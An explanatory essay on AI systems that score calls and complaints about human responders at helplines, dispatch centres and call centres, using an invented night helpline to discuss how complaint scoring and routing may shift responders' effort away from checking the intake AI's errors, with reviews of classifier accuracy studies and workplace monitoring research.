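# How AI scoring of complaints changes the effort of the people who back up the AI

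## How AI scores complaints about the people who back it up

Crisis lines, emergency dispatch centres, nurse advice lines and customer service desks increasingly have an AI answer first. It asks what is wrong and settles simple contacts alone. *Responders* are the people behind the AI who handle contacts from the public: crisis counsellors, dispatchers, advice nurses and service agents. They are also the *backstop* if the service expects them to notice and correct the AI's errors. The AI and the responders together form the *safety net*, which is measured by how many serious cases pass through it without getting help.

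Many services also use AI to judge the responders. Using software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers is called *algorithmic management*. The practice is at least as old as the call centres of the late 1990s. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) describes how programmes there routed calls and set the pace of work. *AI-mediated feedback* is a narrower term for information about a responder's performance that an AI produces, selects or ranks before anyone acts on it.

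A caller's complaint can become feedback of this kind. In *complaint scoring*, an AI rates the complaint's severity, credibility or type. In *complaint routing*, the service uses that score to decide who sees the complaint, how fast, and what consequences follow. When a service does both, a responder who backs up an AI is expected to question that AI, while another AI scores complaints from anyone who disliked how the responder did it.

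### An invented helpline

The Ashby Line, an invented example, is a night-time helpline for health worries and emotional distress, staffed by twelve responders. An intake AI starts every contact by asking questions, then rates its urgency from 1 (advice only) to 4 (send help now). It closes the 1s and 2s without human help and passes the 3s and 4s to a responder with a short summary. When it is quiet, the responders work through a list of contacts the AI has closed, and they may reopen any of them.

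At two in the morning a man of 58 writes in about indigestion and an aching jaw. The intake AI rates him 1, suggests an antacid and closes the contact. Twenty minutes later Nora, an advice nurse, sees the record. She can leave the rating alone or make an *override*, a decision to act against the AI's output. Jaw pain with indigestion can mean a heart attack, so she rings him, but he has already gone to bed. She asks him fourteen questions, a few of them twice, and tells him to go to hospital. He goes, and the tests come back clear. The next day he fills in the complaint form, saying that the nurse was rude and alarmist and that he spent six hours in a waiting room for nothing.

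A complaint AI processes the form and the recording of the call. It rates severity at 3 out of 5 and credibility as high, since the recording confirms the hour and the repeated questions, and classifies the complaint as "attitude". Under the line's rules, a complaint rated 3 goes to the shift supervisor within two days and is added to the responder's file. Three such entries in a quarter start a formal review. A 1 would have gone into a monthly digest, and a 5 straight to the clinical director, with Nora off shift in the meantime. The supervisor speaks to Nora on Thursday, and she returns to the list of closed contacts on Friday night.

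Nora's behaviour can change at several points in this loop. When she reads the list, she chooses whether to open a record and how closely to look at the rating. On the phone, she chooses how many questions to ask and how cautious to be in her advice. After the call she writes notes, and she may start to write them for the complaint AI instead of for the next nurse. When the complaint comes back to her, she can contest it, learn from it or resent it. She does not directly control the intake AI's rating, the caller's decision to complain or the score, though what she does on the phone affects the last two.

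Nothing in the design settles which way she will go. She may work harder, check more and explain herself better to the people she wakes. There are also three less welcome possibilities:

- *Disengagement* is withdrawing effort or avoiding discretionary action while staying in the job: Nora stops opening closed contacts when nobody makes her.
- *Deference* is accepting the AI's output without the checking that the role requires: she opens the record, sees a 1 and moves on.
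- *Deskilling* is a decline in what a person can do unaided, caused by working with AI: after some years of this, the aching jaw no longer strikes her as odd.

In the helpline's log all three may look the same, a rating of 1 that nobody changed.

The quantity at stake is the *catch rate*, the share of the AI's errors that responders detect and correct. Suppose that 100 serious cases reach the Ashby Line in a month, that the intake AI rates 90 of them correctly and marks the other ten as routine, and that responders help everyone whom the AI passes on. The number of serious cases that get through is then

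missed cases = the AI's missed cases × (1 − catch rate).

The service misses two people if the catch rate is 80% and five if it is 50%, even though the AI is equally good in both cases. This calculation excludes trivial contacts that the AI rates as urgent. Those errors count towards the catch rate in general, but they harm nobody directly. Nora's call to the man with the aching jaw was a false alarm, but on the evidence she had at two in the morning, she could not tell him from a man having a heart attack. A service therefore has to accept many false alarms to achieve a high catch rate.

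### Which parts of the loop exist

AI already handles first contact in a number of public services, mostly on lines where emergencies ought to be rare. An overview from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, describes how two counties were using it in March 2025. Jefferson County, Colorado, had used an AI assistant since December 2022, which was processing up to 40% of calls to the administrative line. In Charleston County, South Carolina, an AI call taker named Matthew covered the administrative lines and an online portal. Westcomm Regional Dispatch has since announced that it will phase in AI for non-emergency calls, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). In Britain, Thames Valley and Hampshire police have put AI agents on their non-emergency number, and Staffordshire planned a trial for early 2026,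 according to eWeek's *How AI Is Reshaping Police Call Handling in the UK*.

The NHS App's triage tool is closer to the Ashby Line's intake AI. It asks patients about their symptoms, adapts its follow-up questions to their answers, sometimes requests photographs, and writes a summary for a clinician. According to the health service, as reported in HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026), the tool cut phone queues by 29% in a pilot at a Sussex practice. It is due to reach more than 200,000 patients in London next, and every user of the app by April 2028. Like Nora, a clinician who starts from such a summary depends on the AI having asked the right questions.

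It is hard to say how common this is in American dispatch. In *Survey*, Carey (2026) reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on answers from 740 emergency communications staff. That figure includes both centres that are still comparing products and centres that already use AI to answer calls, and it covers every kind of AI, including transcription. Some dispatchers are resisting. According to Police1's *N.Y. dispatcher union sues, alleging AI tool that answers some non-emergency calls* (2026), a union sued in October 2026 over an AI that answers some non-emergency calls in Onondaga County, New York. The union argues that state law forbids moving government employees' work to AI software.

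AI scoring of staff has also spread through recorded calls. Long Beach, California, receives about 600,000 calls to 911 a year. The minimum under national standards is a quality review of 2% of them, or 12,000 calls, which supervisors used to do by hand. Buono (2026), in *Long Beach to use new AI program to review 911 dispatch calls*, reported in February that the city was piloting GovWorx's CommsCoach AI to review every call. The software scores the dispatcher on professionalism, tone, follow-up questions and judgment, and each call counts in the employee's overall evaluation. The software also flags the calls that supervisors then listen to. The contract costs $68,000 a year, about 11 cents a call, and GovWorx says that around 250 other 911 centres use the product.

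Macomb County, Michigan, bought the same product for $41,000 and planned to use it to evaluate all of its nearly 1,500 daily calls starting in July 2026. A co-founder of GovWorx told the broadcaster WXYZ that a person needs, on average, an hour and 17 minutes to review a seven-minute call. If Macomb's calls are about that long, reviewing all of them by hand would take about 240 people working eight-hour shifts. The review time is the seller's figure, but even a quarter of it would mean about 60 reviewers, enough to explain why centres used to review only a sample of calls.

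Crisis lines had the same idea earlier. Lines for Life, an Oregon organisation, answers calls to 988, the US suicide and crisis line. According to its *Leading the Way with AI Use for Crisis Response and Suicide Prevention*, most call centres listen to about 3% of their calls each month, as Lines for Life once did. It then trained an AI to evaluate calls on criteria such as depth of empathy and use of open-ended questions. It planned to evaluate all its 988 calls this way by the end of 2024, with feedback and coaching for each responder.

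Both organisations have ruled out the other half of the Ashby Line, the intake AI. The head of Long Beach's emergency communications department promised that "AI will not take calls," and the clinical chief of Lines for Life said that AI would never face clients. An AI scores their responders, but the responders don't back up an AI. Anything Long Beach learns about its dispatchers will therefore be about people who have no intake AI to correct or agree with.

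The most detailed account of a scoring scheme comes from a law firm. In October 2026 a whistleblower told the *Guardian* that Co-op Legal Services, which advises on probate, wills and estates, uses an OpenAI system to record and analyse calls and give each a percentage score. By this account the system assesses more than 50 aspects of a call and gives pass and fail scores to managers, who use them to analyse employees' performance. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) reports both the allegation and the firm's reply. The firm agreed that it uses AI to review all customer conversations, presented this as support and coaching for staff, and said that it had received no formal complaints or grievances about the system. One whistleblower and one anonymous colleague, who spoke of distrust, are weak evidence of how the workforce feels. The absence of grievances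 is little better, because employees have to put their names to a grievance.

Similar scoring is used for Kaiser Permanente's advice nurses and in British telecoms and finance call centres. The nurses receive monthly scores, according to *Kaiser Permanente implementing invasive AI surveillance of advice hotline nurses* (2026), an article from the World Socialist Web Site, a party-political outlet. In the call centres, Pannini and Benassi describe a shift from scoring a sample of calls to scoring all of them.

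AI can analyze recorded calls without scoring the operators who took them. According to CISA's overview, supervisors in North Central Texas were testing a program that flags a dispatcher who has taken several tragic calls, so that someone can watch for burnout. Police Professional's *West Yorkshire Police deploys AI in control rooms* describes an AI that searches past control-room calls for signs of vulnerability missing from the operator's notes, and checks whether the caller got the required advice on crime prevention and forensic evidence. NPCC's *AI to unlock intelligence from control room calls* (2026) presents this as a way to learn from old calls, but the same check could easily be used to mark operators down for leaving out advice.

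AI scoring of complaints is the least documented use of AI covered here. *Supporting Complaints Investigation for Nursing and Midwifery Regulatory Agencies* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes an early prototype developed with regulators in the UK, Texas and Australia. The software labels a complaint about a nurse or midwife as high or low risk, based on its text and details such as who submitted it. It was 71% accurate in tests that predate today's far stronger language models. It also gives a confidence score, highlights the words that most influenced the label, and retrieves similar past cases and the relevant entries of the professional code. The regulator can use the label to take high-risk cases first, the simplest form of routing, and a case manager makes the final decision. No live use of the prototype has come to light. ALTEN, a vendor, says in *AI simplifies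 healthcare complaints management* that its commercial tool for hospitals sorts incoming texts into complaints, concerns and compliments and identifies the staff and departments they name.

The system most similar to the Ashby Line's complaint AI is used by London's Metropolitan Police. Their software gives each officer a risk score and flags those above a set threshold to the Directorate of Professional Standards. According to Police Professional's *MPS confirms the use of AI to spot potential misconduct*, the inputs include large numbers of public complaints, whether or not they were upheld. The law firm CMS dates the first reports of the pilot to February 2026. The Police Federation called the approach "automated suspicion". Unlike the Ashby Line's AI, which rates each complaint, the police software rates the officer, combining complaints with other data such as changes in the officer's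 finances. Police officers also don't have the job of catching an AI's mistakes.

A short search in December 2026 found no service that uses AI to handle first contact, score staff and triage complaints about those staff. One may still exist, because a call centre that already uses AI to answer calls and score its agents would only need to connect its complaint form to AI as well.

### Recorded calls and reported complaints

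Most of these deployments score recordings, which cover every call a responder takes, whereas an AI that scores complaints covers only what somebody chose to report.

Suppose that Nora handles 1,500 contacts in a quarter and that one caller in a thousand complains. If the Ashby Line scored each of her recordings out of 100, one call at zero instead of 100 would lower her average by less than a tenth of a point. She would get only one or two complaints, but each one with a severity of 3 takes her a third of the way to a formal review. A responder could reasonably ignore a bad mark under call scoring but worry a lot about the same call under complaint scoring. The routing rules determine how much each complaint counts, and the service can change them without changing the AI.

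Scoring every recording also misses some failures. If Nora never opens the closed record of the man with the aching jaw, she makes no call, and the software has nothing of hers to score. The man or his family could in principle complain about that omission, but only if they learned that a nurse might have looked and did not. Both methods are therefore weakest at measuring unprompted checks, the part of her work that makes her a backstop.

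Researchers have studied parts of the loop, but no study found so far tests all of it. Experiments on AI evaluation look at how people act when they know an AI is rating them. Research on policing and medicine looks at how officers and doctors act under the threat of complaints, usually ones that humans read. Automation research and studies of people who review AI decisions cover what Nora does when she sees a rating of 1 and agrees or disagrees, but generally without the threat of a complaint. Most of the evidence from working services concerns scored recordings. Applying it to complaints means assuming that responders treat a score on every call much as they treat a rare complaint that has consequences.

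## What a complaint measures and what it misses

Before the Ashby Line receives a complaint, a caller has to notice that something went wrong, hold the helpline responsible, decide that complaining is worth the trouble and find the form. Cases drop out at each step, so the complaints that arrive are a selected sample of what happened on the line.

A count of complaints differs from a count of errors or bad outcomes. An *error* is a decision by a responder or the AI that was wrong on the evidence available at the time. A *bad outcome* is harm to a caller, which can follow a sensible decision. A low *satisfaction score* also differs from a complaint, because the service asks for it. In *From TextBlob to LLM Agents*, Vidigal (2026) examined five years of satisfaction ratings at Yugabyte, a database company, where only about 8% of customers answered the survey. Vidigal points out that a customer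 may be angry about a system failure and still give the support staff a good rating for fixing it.

Most people who believe that poor care harmed them never complain in writing. Hotvedt and Førde (2013), in *Doctors are to blame for perceived medical adverse events*, surveyed nearly 13,000 people aged 30 or over in the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø. Among those who said that inadequate examination or treatment had had serious consequences for them, about 40% had considered complaining, but only 7% of the men and 14% of the women had done so in writing. Many written complaints also had another cause. Of the 253 people who had ever made one, 48% reported such an event in their own care and 29% in a relative's. The respondents decided for themselves what counted as harm, so neither the reported harms nor the complaints include errors that no patient noticed.

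*Customer Healthcare Complaints in Brazil Are Seldom about Medical Errors*, which also reviews research from other countries, cites an estimate that consumers complain only if they expect it to be worth the effort. A caller in a suicidal crisis may have little energy to complain.

### Four cases

How the responder used the AI's rating affects what the caller can notice. In this table, a decision is right if it matched what the caller turned out to need. The entries follow from the design of the Ashby Line. No study found so far counts complaints this way.

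| The responder | Who would notice | Who would complain | Who would take the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| overrides the AI rightly | The caller, who gets help that the AI had not offered | A few callers who did not want the help | The responder |
| overrides the AI wrongly | The caller, after a wasted journey or a delay in getting help | Callers who lost time or sleep, or who came to harm | The responder, who went against the AI on the record |
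| agrees with the AI rightly | Almost nobody | Callers who wanted more than they needed | The service or its AI, and sometimes the responder |
| agrees with the AI wrongly | Often nobody | Hardly anyone, unless a family asks for the records | Usually nobody; if the case comes to light, the responder, who can point to the AI's rating |

The AI errors that matter most are those the responder lets pass, because that is how a serious case gets missed. If the man with the aching jaw had died of a heart attack after Nora saw the 1 and moved on, his widow would probably have thought him unlucky. Unless she learned that a nurse had let a wrong rating stand, she could not complain about Nora, and Nora's file would show no complaint. A responder with a catch rate of 50% can therefore have as few complaints as one with 80%, or fewer, since the more careful responder makes more phone calls that people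 can complain about.

When people do see a failure, they tend to blame a person. In Tromsø, 62% of those who reported harm to themselves held their general practitioner responsible, 39% a hospital doctor, and 19% failing routines or poor cooperation; they could name more than one. Hotvedt and Førde collected these answers in 2007 and 2008, long before AIs answered calls, and callers may blame software more readily than routines. If they don't, they will name Nora in their complaints even when the intake AI made the original mistake.

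### A justified override that angers the caller

Nora's actual call to the man with the aching jaw doesn't fit neatly into the table. Judged by the outcome, she was wrong to override the AI, but she was right to ring him given the evidence she had at the time.

Suppose one in ten callers with jaw pain and indigestion is having a heart attack. A nurse who rings ten of them makes the right decision each time, but disturbs nine people at night who aren't having one. A colleague who rings none looks like the better nurse if judged only by complaints, because nine of her callers are content and probably no one connects the serious harm to the tenth with her.

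To score Nora fairly, the complaint AI would need the information she had when she decided to ring. The Ashby Line gives it the complaint form, which describes the outcome, and the recording, which starts after that decision. Neither includes the intake record that made her suspicious.

An override can also anger a caller who did need help, for example when a crisis counsellor sends an ambulance that the caller refused. The Tromsø survey offers some support for this, since people who had at some time felt persuaded into an examination or treatment they did not want had 3.6 times the odds of reporting that inadequate care had seriously harmed them. The survey does not show that the pressure made them feel harmed. Among those who reported harm, the people who had felt persuaded were not significantly more likely to complain in writing, which leaves open whether pressure leads to complaints.

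### How well AI classifies complaints

Services have a practical reason to want help with complaints. *An Intelligent System for Classifying Patient Complaints Using Machine Learning* (2025) reports that one hospital in Hangzhou, China, received about 25 complaints a day, of which staff could deal with about ten.

The test closest to the Ashby Line's complaint AI used 1,816 complaints that seven public clinics in Singapore received in 2021, roughly one for every 925 visits to a doctor. Koh, Wong and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models*. Trained coders labeled each complaint by topic, severity, stage of care and harm. The researchers then gave the same task to GPT-3.5 turbo, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all models from 2024 or earlier. The paper's summary gives accuracies from 58.4% to 95.5%, depending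 on the label, but the full results also include an accuracy of 51.7%.

The 95.5% is the software's accuracy at telling complaints of moderate harm from all the others. That is barely better than never using the label, which would have been right 95.4% of the time because only 4.6% of the complaints involved moderate harm.

*Cohen's kappa* is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. Take the share of cases on which two raters agree, and the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Then

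kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. GPT-4o mini, for example, gave the same severity as the coders for 53.9% of complaints. Its published kappa of about 0.23 implies that chance alone would have produced about 40.4% agreement, since (0.539 − 0.404) / (1 − 0.404) is about 0.23. Across all the labels, kappa ranged from 0.114, for GPT-3.5 turbo on harm, to 0.623, for GPT-4o mini on the broad topic of the complaint.

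The models did worst on the labels that matter most for routing complaints. All three had a kappa between 0.20 and 0.24 on severity, even though Koh and colleagues gave them the correct category of each complaint before asking how severe it was. Calling every complaint "medium" would have matched the coders 54.7% of the time, slightly more often than any of the models did. Koh and colleagues still suggest that services could use language models to pass high-risk complaints to senior staff, but their severity results are a poor basis for that, at least with these models.

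In the Singapore data, a patient wrote that a doctor had been impatient and had rushed the consultation when asked about test results. The coders filed this under respect and patient rights, but the models filed it under listening or under institutional processes, a category that covers waiting times and bureaucracy. The label affects whether the complaint seems to be about the doctor's manners or the clinic's timetable. On the Ashby Line, it could determine whether the complaint goes into a responder's file at all.

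Low agreement with human coders need not mean that the AI is wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu and Tian (2026) had five language models and three trained people label 2,560 messages that educators had sent to an AI platform. The models agreed with the people much less than the people agreed with one another. Yet an expert who compared 855 pairs of answers, without knowing their source, preferred the human and the AI labels about equally often. For several labels, the expert rejected a reading that the human coders shared. This was one expert judging educators' messages, so it doesn't show that the severity scores from Singapore were right, but it weakens the assumption that the human label is always correct. Koh and colleagues found that judgments of severity and harm relied heavily on the complainant's wording. If so, a responder who treated two callers the same way could receive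 different scores because one of them writes more forcefully.

Other systems have had more success at sorting texts by type. The Hangzhou system, which uses older machine learning rather than a language model, was 91% accurate on 376 complaints from a second hospital. Its developers advise caution with one of its four types, complaints about staff members' sense of responsibility, which is probably the type closest to a responder's conduct. In *From Staff Messages to Actionable Insights* (2025), OpenAI's o3 sorted messages from hospital call-centre staff with 79.2% accuracy and GPT-5 with 76.2%. There is no known test of a 2026 model rating the severity of real complaints, so the Singapore figures may understate what a service could achieve today.

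### How well AI scores calls

Studies of recorded calls often report *F1*, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of the AI's flags that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the real cases that the AI finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. It also depends on how common the real cases are. In *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models*, a model identified high-risk calls to a Chinese hotline with an F1 of 0.80. But about half of the 1,057 calls were high-risk, so flagging every call would have scored 0.66.

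Imel, Pace and colleagues (2024) trained a model to detect whether crisis counsellors had assessed a caller's risk of suicide. The model was small and specialised by today's standards. Their coding team labelled all 193,257 statements in 476 calls. The model averaged an F1 of 0.86 for whole calls and 0.66 for single statements, and it scored lower on some rare labels. Four of the researchers hold equity in a company that three of them co-founded.

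A supervisor can use the model to check fairly reliably whether a counsellor assessed the risk somewhere in the call (0.86). The model is much less reliable at identifying the sentence where this happened (0.66), which counsellors would want to see before accepting the score. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.66 means that about a third of the flagged statements are wrong and that the model misses about a third of the real ones.

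In more recent tests, AI has matched human raters on some of this work. *Are you an AI?* (2026) covers crisis-counselling chats in which clients suspected that the counsellor was a machine. When labelling how the counsellors responded, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, agreed with the human labels (kappa 0.89) about as closely as two humans agreed with each other (0.87). Both the AI and the humans did far worse at identifying what the counsellor had done to arouse suspicion, with an F1 of 0.44 for the AI and 0.37 between humans. A complaint AI has a similar task when it decides what a responder did to provoke a complaint.

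In *DistressBench* (2026), a panel of AI judges scored replies to people in distress against a checklist. The panel's kappa was 0.73, compared with 0.64 among three human raters. On a stricter reading, which averages over the checklist's separate dimensions, the figures fall to 0.56 and 0.43. Results on severity were less encouraging in *MHSafeEval* (2026), where an AI rated the harm in 100 counselling dialogues from 1 to 5 and two experts said whether each was harmful. When a rating of 2 or more counted as "harmful", the AI agreed with the experts on 78% to 87% of the dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, a sign that one answer was far more common than the other. Both benchmarks test AI systems as counsellors, so their results may not apply to Nora, who pauses, repeats herself and talks over people.

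### The dispatch academy's objection

The International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, which writes scripted questions for call takers, doubts that AI can yet score emergency calls properly. *AI-Based Quality Assurance*, a column in its IAED Journal, gives chest pain as an example. An AI that only checks whether the call taker asked about chest pain would pass "Has she had any chest pain?", although the question leaves open whether the pain is happening now or happened last week. It would also pass "She doesn't have chest pain, does she?", which invites the caller to say no. In the academy's view, a difference of a word or two can be lethal. The column counts at least twelve parts of a call that need different kinds of review, and concludes that nobody can currently do even reasonable quality assurance on every call.

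The academy has a stake in this. In the same column, it tells AI vendors that they have no right to use its protocols and announces that its own AI reviewer is nearly ready. Its example is still a good one, because detecting that a topic came up, as the model for suicide risk assessment does, is different from judging whether the responder raised it well.

The best reply is that most calls would otherwise get no review. Long Beach's supervisors were supposed to check about 2% of calls by hand, which Long Beach Post's *AI will soon listen to and review 911 calls in Long Beach* describes as the aim of a short-staffed group. In The Seattle Times' *Seattle uses AI to help triage divert 911 medical calls* (2026), a fire official similarly says that staff can review only a small percentage of medical calls and that the AI can quickly check many more. Even a crude check of the other 98% would find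 calls in which nobody asked about chest pain, and a supervisor could then listen to them.

Human reviewers can also score the same case differently. Priority Dispatch's *Announcing the Release of AQUA v8.1.40.1014* (2025) describes a new function in the review software that the company publishes with the academy, which makes unscored copies of a case so that reviewers can calibrate their scoring. They would not need this if they always agreed. The columnist's example also partly reflects a badly chosen question. A service could instead ask the AI whether the call taker used the scripted words, a comparison that software does well.

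This reply is convincing as long as the AI only chooses calls for a supervisor to hear. It is weaker where the score itself counts in a dispatcher's evaluation, as Buono reports it does in Long Beach, because a crude check would then give full marks for a leading question. It also helps Nora less than it helps a dispatcher, because an AI can compare the words of dispatchers who follow a protocol with their script, but nobody can write a complete script for noticing that another AI has made a mistake.

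### A thousand complaints

Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when serious complaints are rare. In an invented example, a service receives 1,000 complaints, of which 50 are serious. Its AI has a *sensitivity* (also called recall) of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the serious complaints, and a *specificity* of 90%, meaning that it does not flag 90% of the others. Flagged complaints go to a manager at once, and the rest join a slow queue.

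| | Flagged | Slow queue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not serious | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged complaints, or 32%, are serious. Five serious ones wait in the slow queue among 855 that are not.

Vidigal's data from Yugabyte are close to this case, although they cover low satisfaction ratings rather than complaints. Of 533 rated support requests, 26 (4.9%) had a bad rating. The best of twelve language models, Gemini 3 Flash, found 17 of the 26. Its precision was 23.9%, so it also flagged about 54 satisfied customers, a specificity of 89%. An earlier system at the company was 96.4% accurate but found no dissatisfied customers.

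All twelve models, the newest from February 2026, missed the same five unhappy customers. One had asked for a licence in polite, ordinary words and then waited two weeks for it. Vidigal had told the models to look for emotional language, and the delay was not in the text they read. A more capable model would not necessarily do better with the same text. Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive model in the test, found fewer of the dissatisfied customers than the cheaper Haiku 4.5.

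The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on what counts as serious. In the Singapore data, 4.7% of complaints involved moderate or major harm, but the coders rated 20.8% as high in severity. With the same 90% sensitivity and specificity, about 70% of flags would be correct at the higher rate. In *The hidden dangers in routine medical complaints*, 361 of 987 complaints at one institution involved harm to a patient. At that rate, about 84% of flags would be correct. A service that wants staff to trust its flags needs to know its own rate of serious complaints.

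Yugabyte can tolerate three false alarms for every real one, since an engineer can dismiss most of them in seconds. On the Ashby Line, a false alarm leads to a talk between the responder and the supervisor and an entry in the responder's file. If the line used the classifier from the invented example, and all twelve responders handled as many contacts as Nora and drew complaints at the same rate, they would receive about 72 complaints a year in total. The AI would flag about ten, of which seven would not be serious, and the staff would probably hear about most of those seven. It would leave a serious complaint in the slow queue about once every three years.

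No study found so far measures what responders come to believe about such a score, but a responder who gets few complaints could learn little about it from experience. The AI rates how serious a complaint is, not whether the responder behaved badly. Suppose that responders were at fault in 60% of the serious complaints and 20% of the others. They would then be at fault in 33% of the flagged complaints and 20% of those in the slow queue. The flag therefore carries some information about conduct, which a manager with a thousand complaints could demonstrate. Nora gets about six complaints a year and, on average, less than one flag, so she could not distinguish this score from one that only tracks how angry the caller was. Unless the service shows her the reasons for a score and lets her contest it, she has little reason to believe that better work would improve it.

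## Effort: whether AI scoring raises it or redirects it

A responder who cannot work out what drives her score may still work differently because she has one. On the Ashby Line, Nora could work harder by taking more calls in a shift (*quantity*), by looking longer at each record and listening more closely to each caller (*attention*), or by doing more work that isn't in any script, such as ringing the man with the aching jaw after the AI had closed his case (*initiative*). A scoring system can raise one of these and lower another. A backstop needs attention and initiative most, but quantity is much easier to count, and most research on AI scoring measures quantity or something close to it.

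### Why monitoring should raise effort

Economists usually begin with a worker who would rather do less. She skips a step when the trouble it saves is worth more to her than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose that leaving out one question is worth $1 to a dispatcher and that getting caught would cost her $20. If supervisors review 2% of calls, the omission costs her 40 cents on average, so she leaves the question out. If an AI reviews every call and never misses an omission, leaving it out costs her the full $20. Even an AI that catches only one omission in ten would raise the average cost to $2, which is enough to make her ask the question. On this argument, reviewing every call can make up for a good deal of inaccuracy.

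Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor tested the theory in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), an experiment with American telemarketers who asked people to donate to a nonprofit. There were 768 telemarketers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. They earned more if they reported more pledges, so they had a reason to invent some, and the company called a sample of donors back to check. The researchers varied how much of this checking the employees could see. When there seemed to be less of it, some employees reported many more false pledges, as the theory predicts, but many others did not. Those who took advantage tended to regard the employer as unfair or uncaring, according to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab.

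The callbacks checked what the company cared about, whether a pledge was real. The equivalent on the Ashby Line would be a senior nurse reopening some of the records that Nora has marked as checked. An AI that scores complaints about Nora's manners checks something else. Nobody scores Nora's work on closed contacts, and it depends on the same goodwill that kept some telemarketers honest. A score she considers unfair could reduce that goodwill. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, because the researchers did not vary how fairly the company treated people, and the monitors were human.

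### An hour of Nora's time

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the main objection in a 1991 paper on jobs with several tasks. If an employer can measure only some of the tasks, rewarding those will draw effort away from the rest. An employer who cares enough about an unmeasured task may do better to weaken the reward for the measured ones, or even pay a flat wage.

Suppose that Nora has an hour with no urgent calls. She can spend c minutes on courtesy, such as explaining her advice again or ringing back an annoyed caller. She can spend k minutes checking contacts that the AI has closed, and r minutes resting. The complaint AI's scores reflect her courtesy but not her checking. Let the value of the hour to her be

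(1 + s)√c + √k + √r, where c + k + r = 60.

Because of the square roots, each extra minute Nora spends on any use is worth less to her than the one before. The number s is the extra value that the score adds to courtesy. Nora gets the most out of the hour when one more minute would be worth the same to her in every use, which happens when r = k and c = (1 + s)² × k.

| | No scoring (s = 0) | Scored courtesy (s = 1) |
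|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Checking the AI | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Rest | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| All work | 40 minutes | 50 minutes |

Scoring makes Nora work 25% more, as the standard argument predicts, but it halves the time she spends checking the AI. Her supervisor would see a busier nurse and probably happier callers. But if all the responders halved their checking time and the catch rate fell in proportion, from 80% to 40%, the line would miss six of the ten serious cases that the AI wrongly closes each month, instead of two.

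The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the tasks competing for the same minutes. If Nora had plenty of idle time, and every idle minute were worth the same to her, the extra courtesy would come entirely out of that time and she would check as much as before. The tasks could also help each other. A nurse who has read the intake record closely repeats fewer questions, so rewarding courtesy might even encourage her to read it. Both are possible, but the responders do their checking in the quiet stretches of the night, when they would otherwise rest or smooth things over with a caller. The model also makes the Ashby Line look better than it is by treating checking as merely unrewarded, when a call to a sleeping man can bring a complaint.

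Rewards have had broadly similar side effects in call centres. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* describes a field experiment with more than 80 workers and 6,500 calls to donors. Paying workers by their rank against one another raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but also led to considerable cheating and sabotage of colleagues. Pay based on rank is a stronger incentive than most AI scores provide, and the harm was misconduct, whereas Nora would only be neglecting a task that nobody counts.

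### Gains from AI feedback

The best evidence that AI feedback improves work comes from a debt-collection call centre. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, analysed an experiment on 265 new employees who each made 100 calls a day for a month. Every day the employees received an email listing their mistakes from the day before, with better wording for each. An AI wrote the emails for half of them and managers wrote the rest, after assessing five calls per employee in either case. The company also varied, independently, whether it told employees that the feedback came from an AI or from a manager, so about half of them were misinformed. These are the average daily amounts that each group collected, in local currency:

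| Who really wrote the feedback | Employees told "AI" | Employees told "manager" |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Managers | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Feedback written by the AI raised collections by 12.9% overall, which Tong and colleagues call the *deployment effect*. Telling employees that their feedback came from an AI, whether or not it did, lowered collections by 5.4% (the *disclosure effect*). An employer that tells employees the truth about the source of their feedback can only be in the top left or bottom right cell of the table, so it gains about 7% by switching to AI.

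The AI's advantage came from finding more to correct. Its emails listed about 24 mistakes each, compared with 11 in the managers' emails, and offered more advice on each mistake. Among employees who received the AI's feedback, those who thought a manager had written it had stopped making about 18 of their first week's mistakes by the fourth week, compared with about 14 for those who knew it came from an AI. In a survey, employees who had heard that the feedback came from an AI trusted it less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. Responders who back up an AI could easily have the same worry, since they work every day beside a system that might replace them.

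Nobody in this experiment risked much by getting a bad report. The human resources department decided promotions and dismissals, and the only job of the managers who wrote feedback was training. On the Ashby Line, by contrast, three complaints rated 3 start a formal review. The debt collectors also had a fixed number of calls and one obvious measure of success, the money they brought in, so we can't tell from the experiment whether feedback drew effort away from something unmeasured. Tong and colleagues found a smaller disclosure effect among longer-serving employees and suggest giving AI feedback to veterans and human feedback to novices. That advice goes well beyond the data, because the longest-serving employee in the experiment had been there for only seven months.

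An employer can also put a person between the AI and the worker. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studied 147 call-centre agents at a European financial company, using almost 188,000 calls from 2023. Each agent had regular one-to-one sessions with a trainer, who used to pick three calls to prepare. The company then gave the trainers of two of its five teams an AI analysis of every call, covering its topic, the agent's communication style, and the time spent talking or on hold. The trainers decided what to pass on, and the agents never had direct access to the AI's data. Calls became about a minute shorter on average (roughly 10%). Customer satisfaction rose slightly, though the evidence for that is weak.

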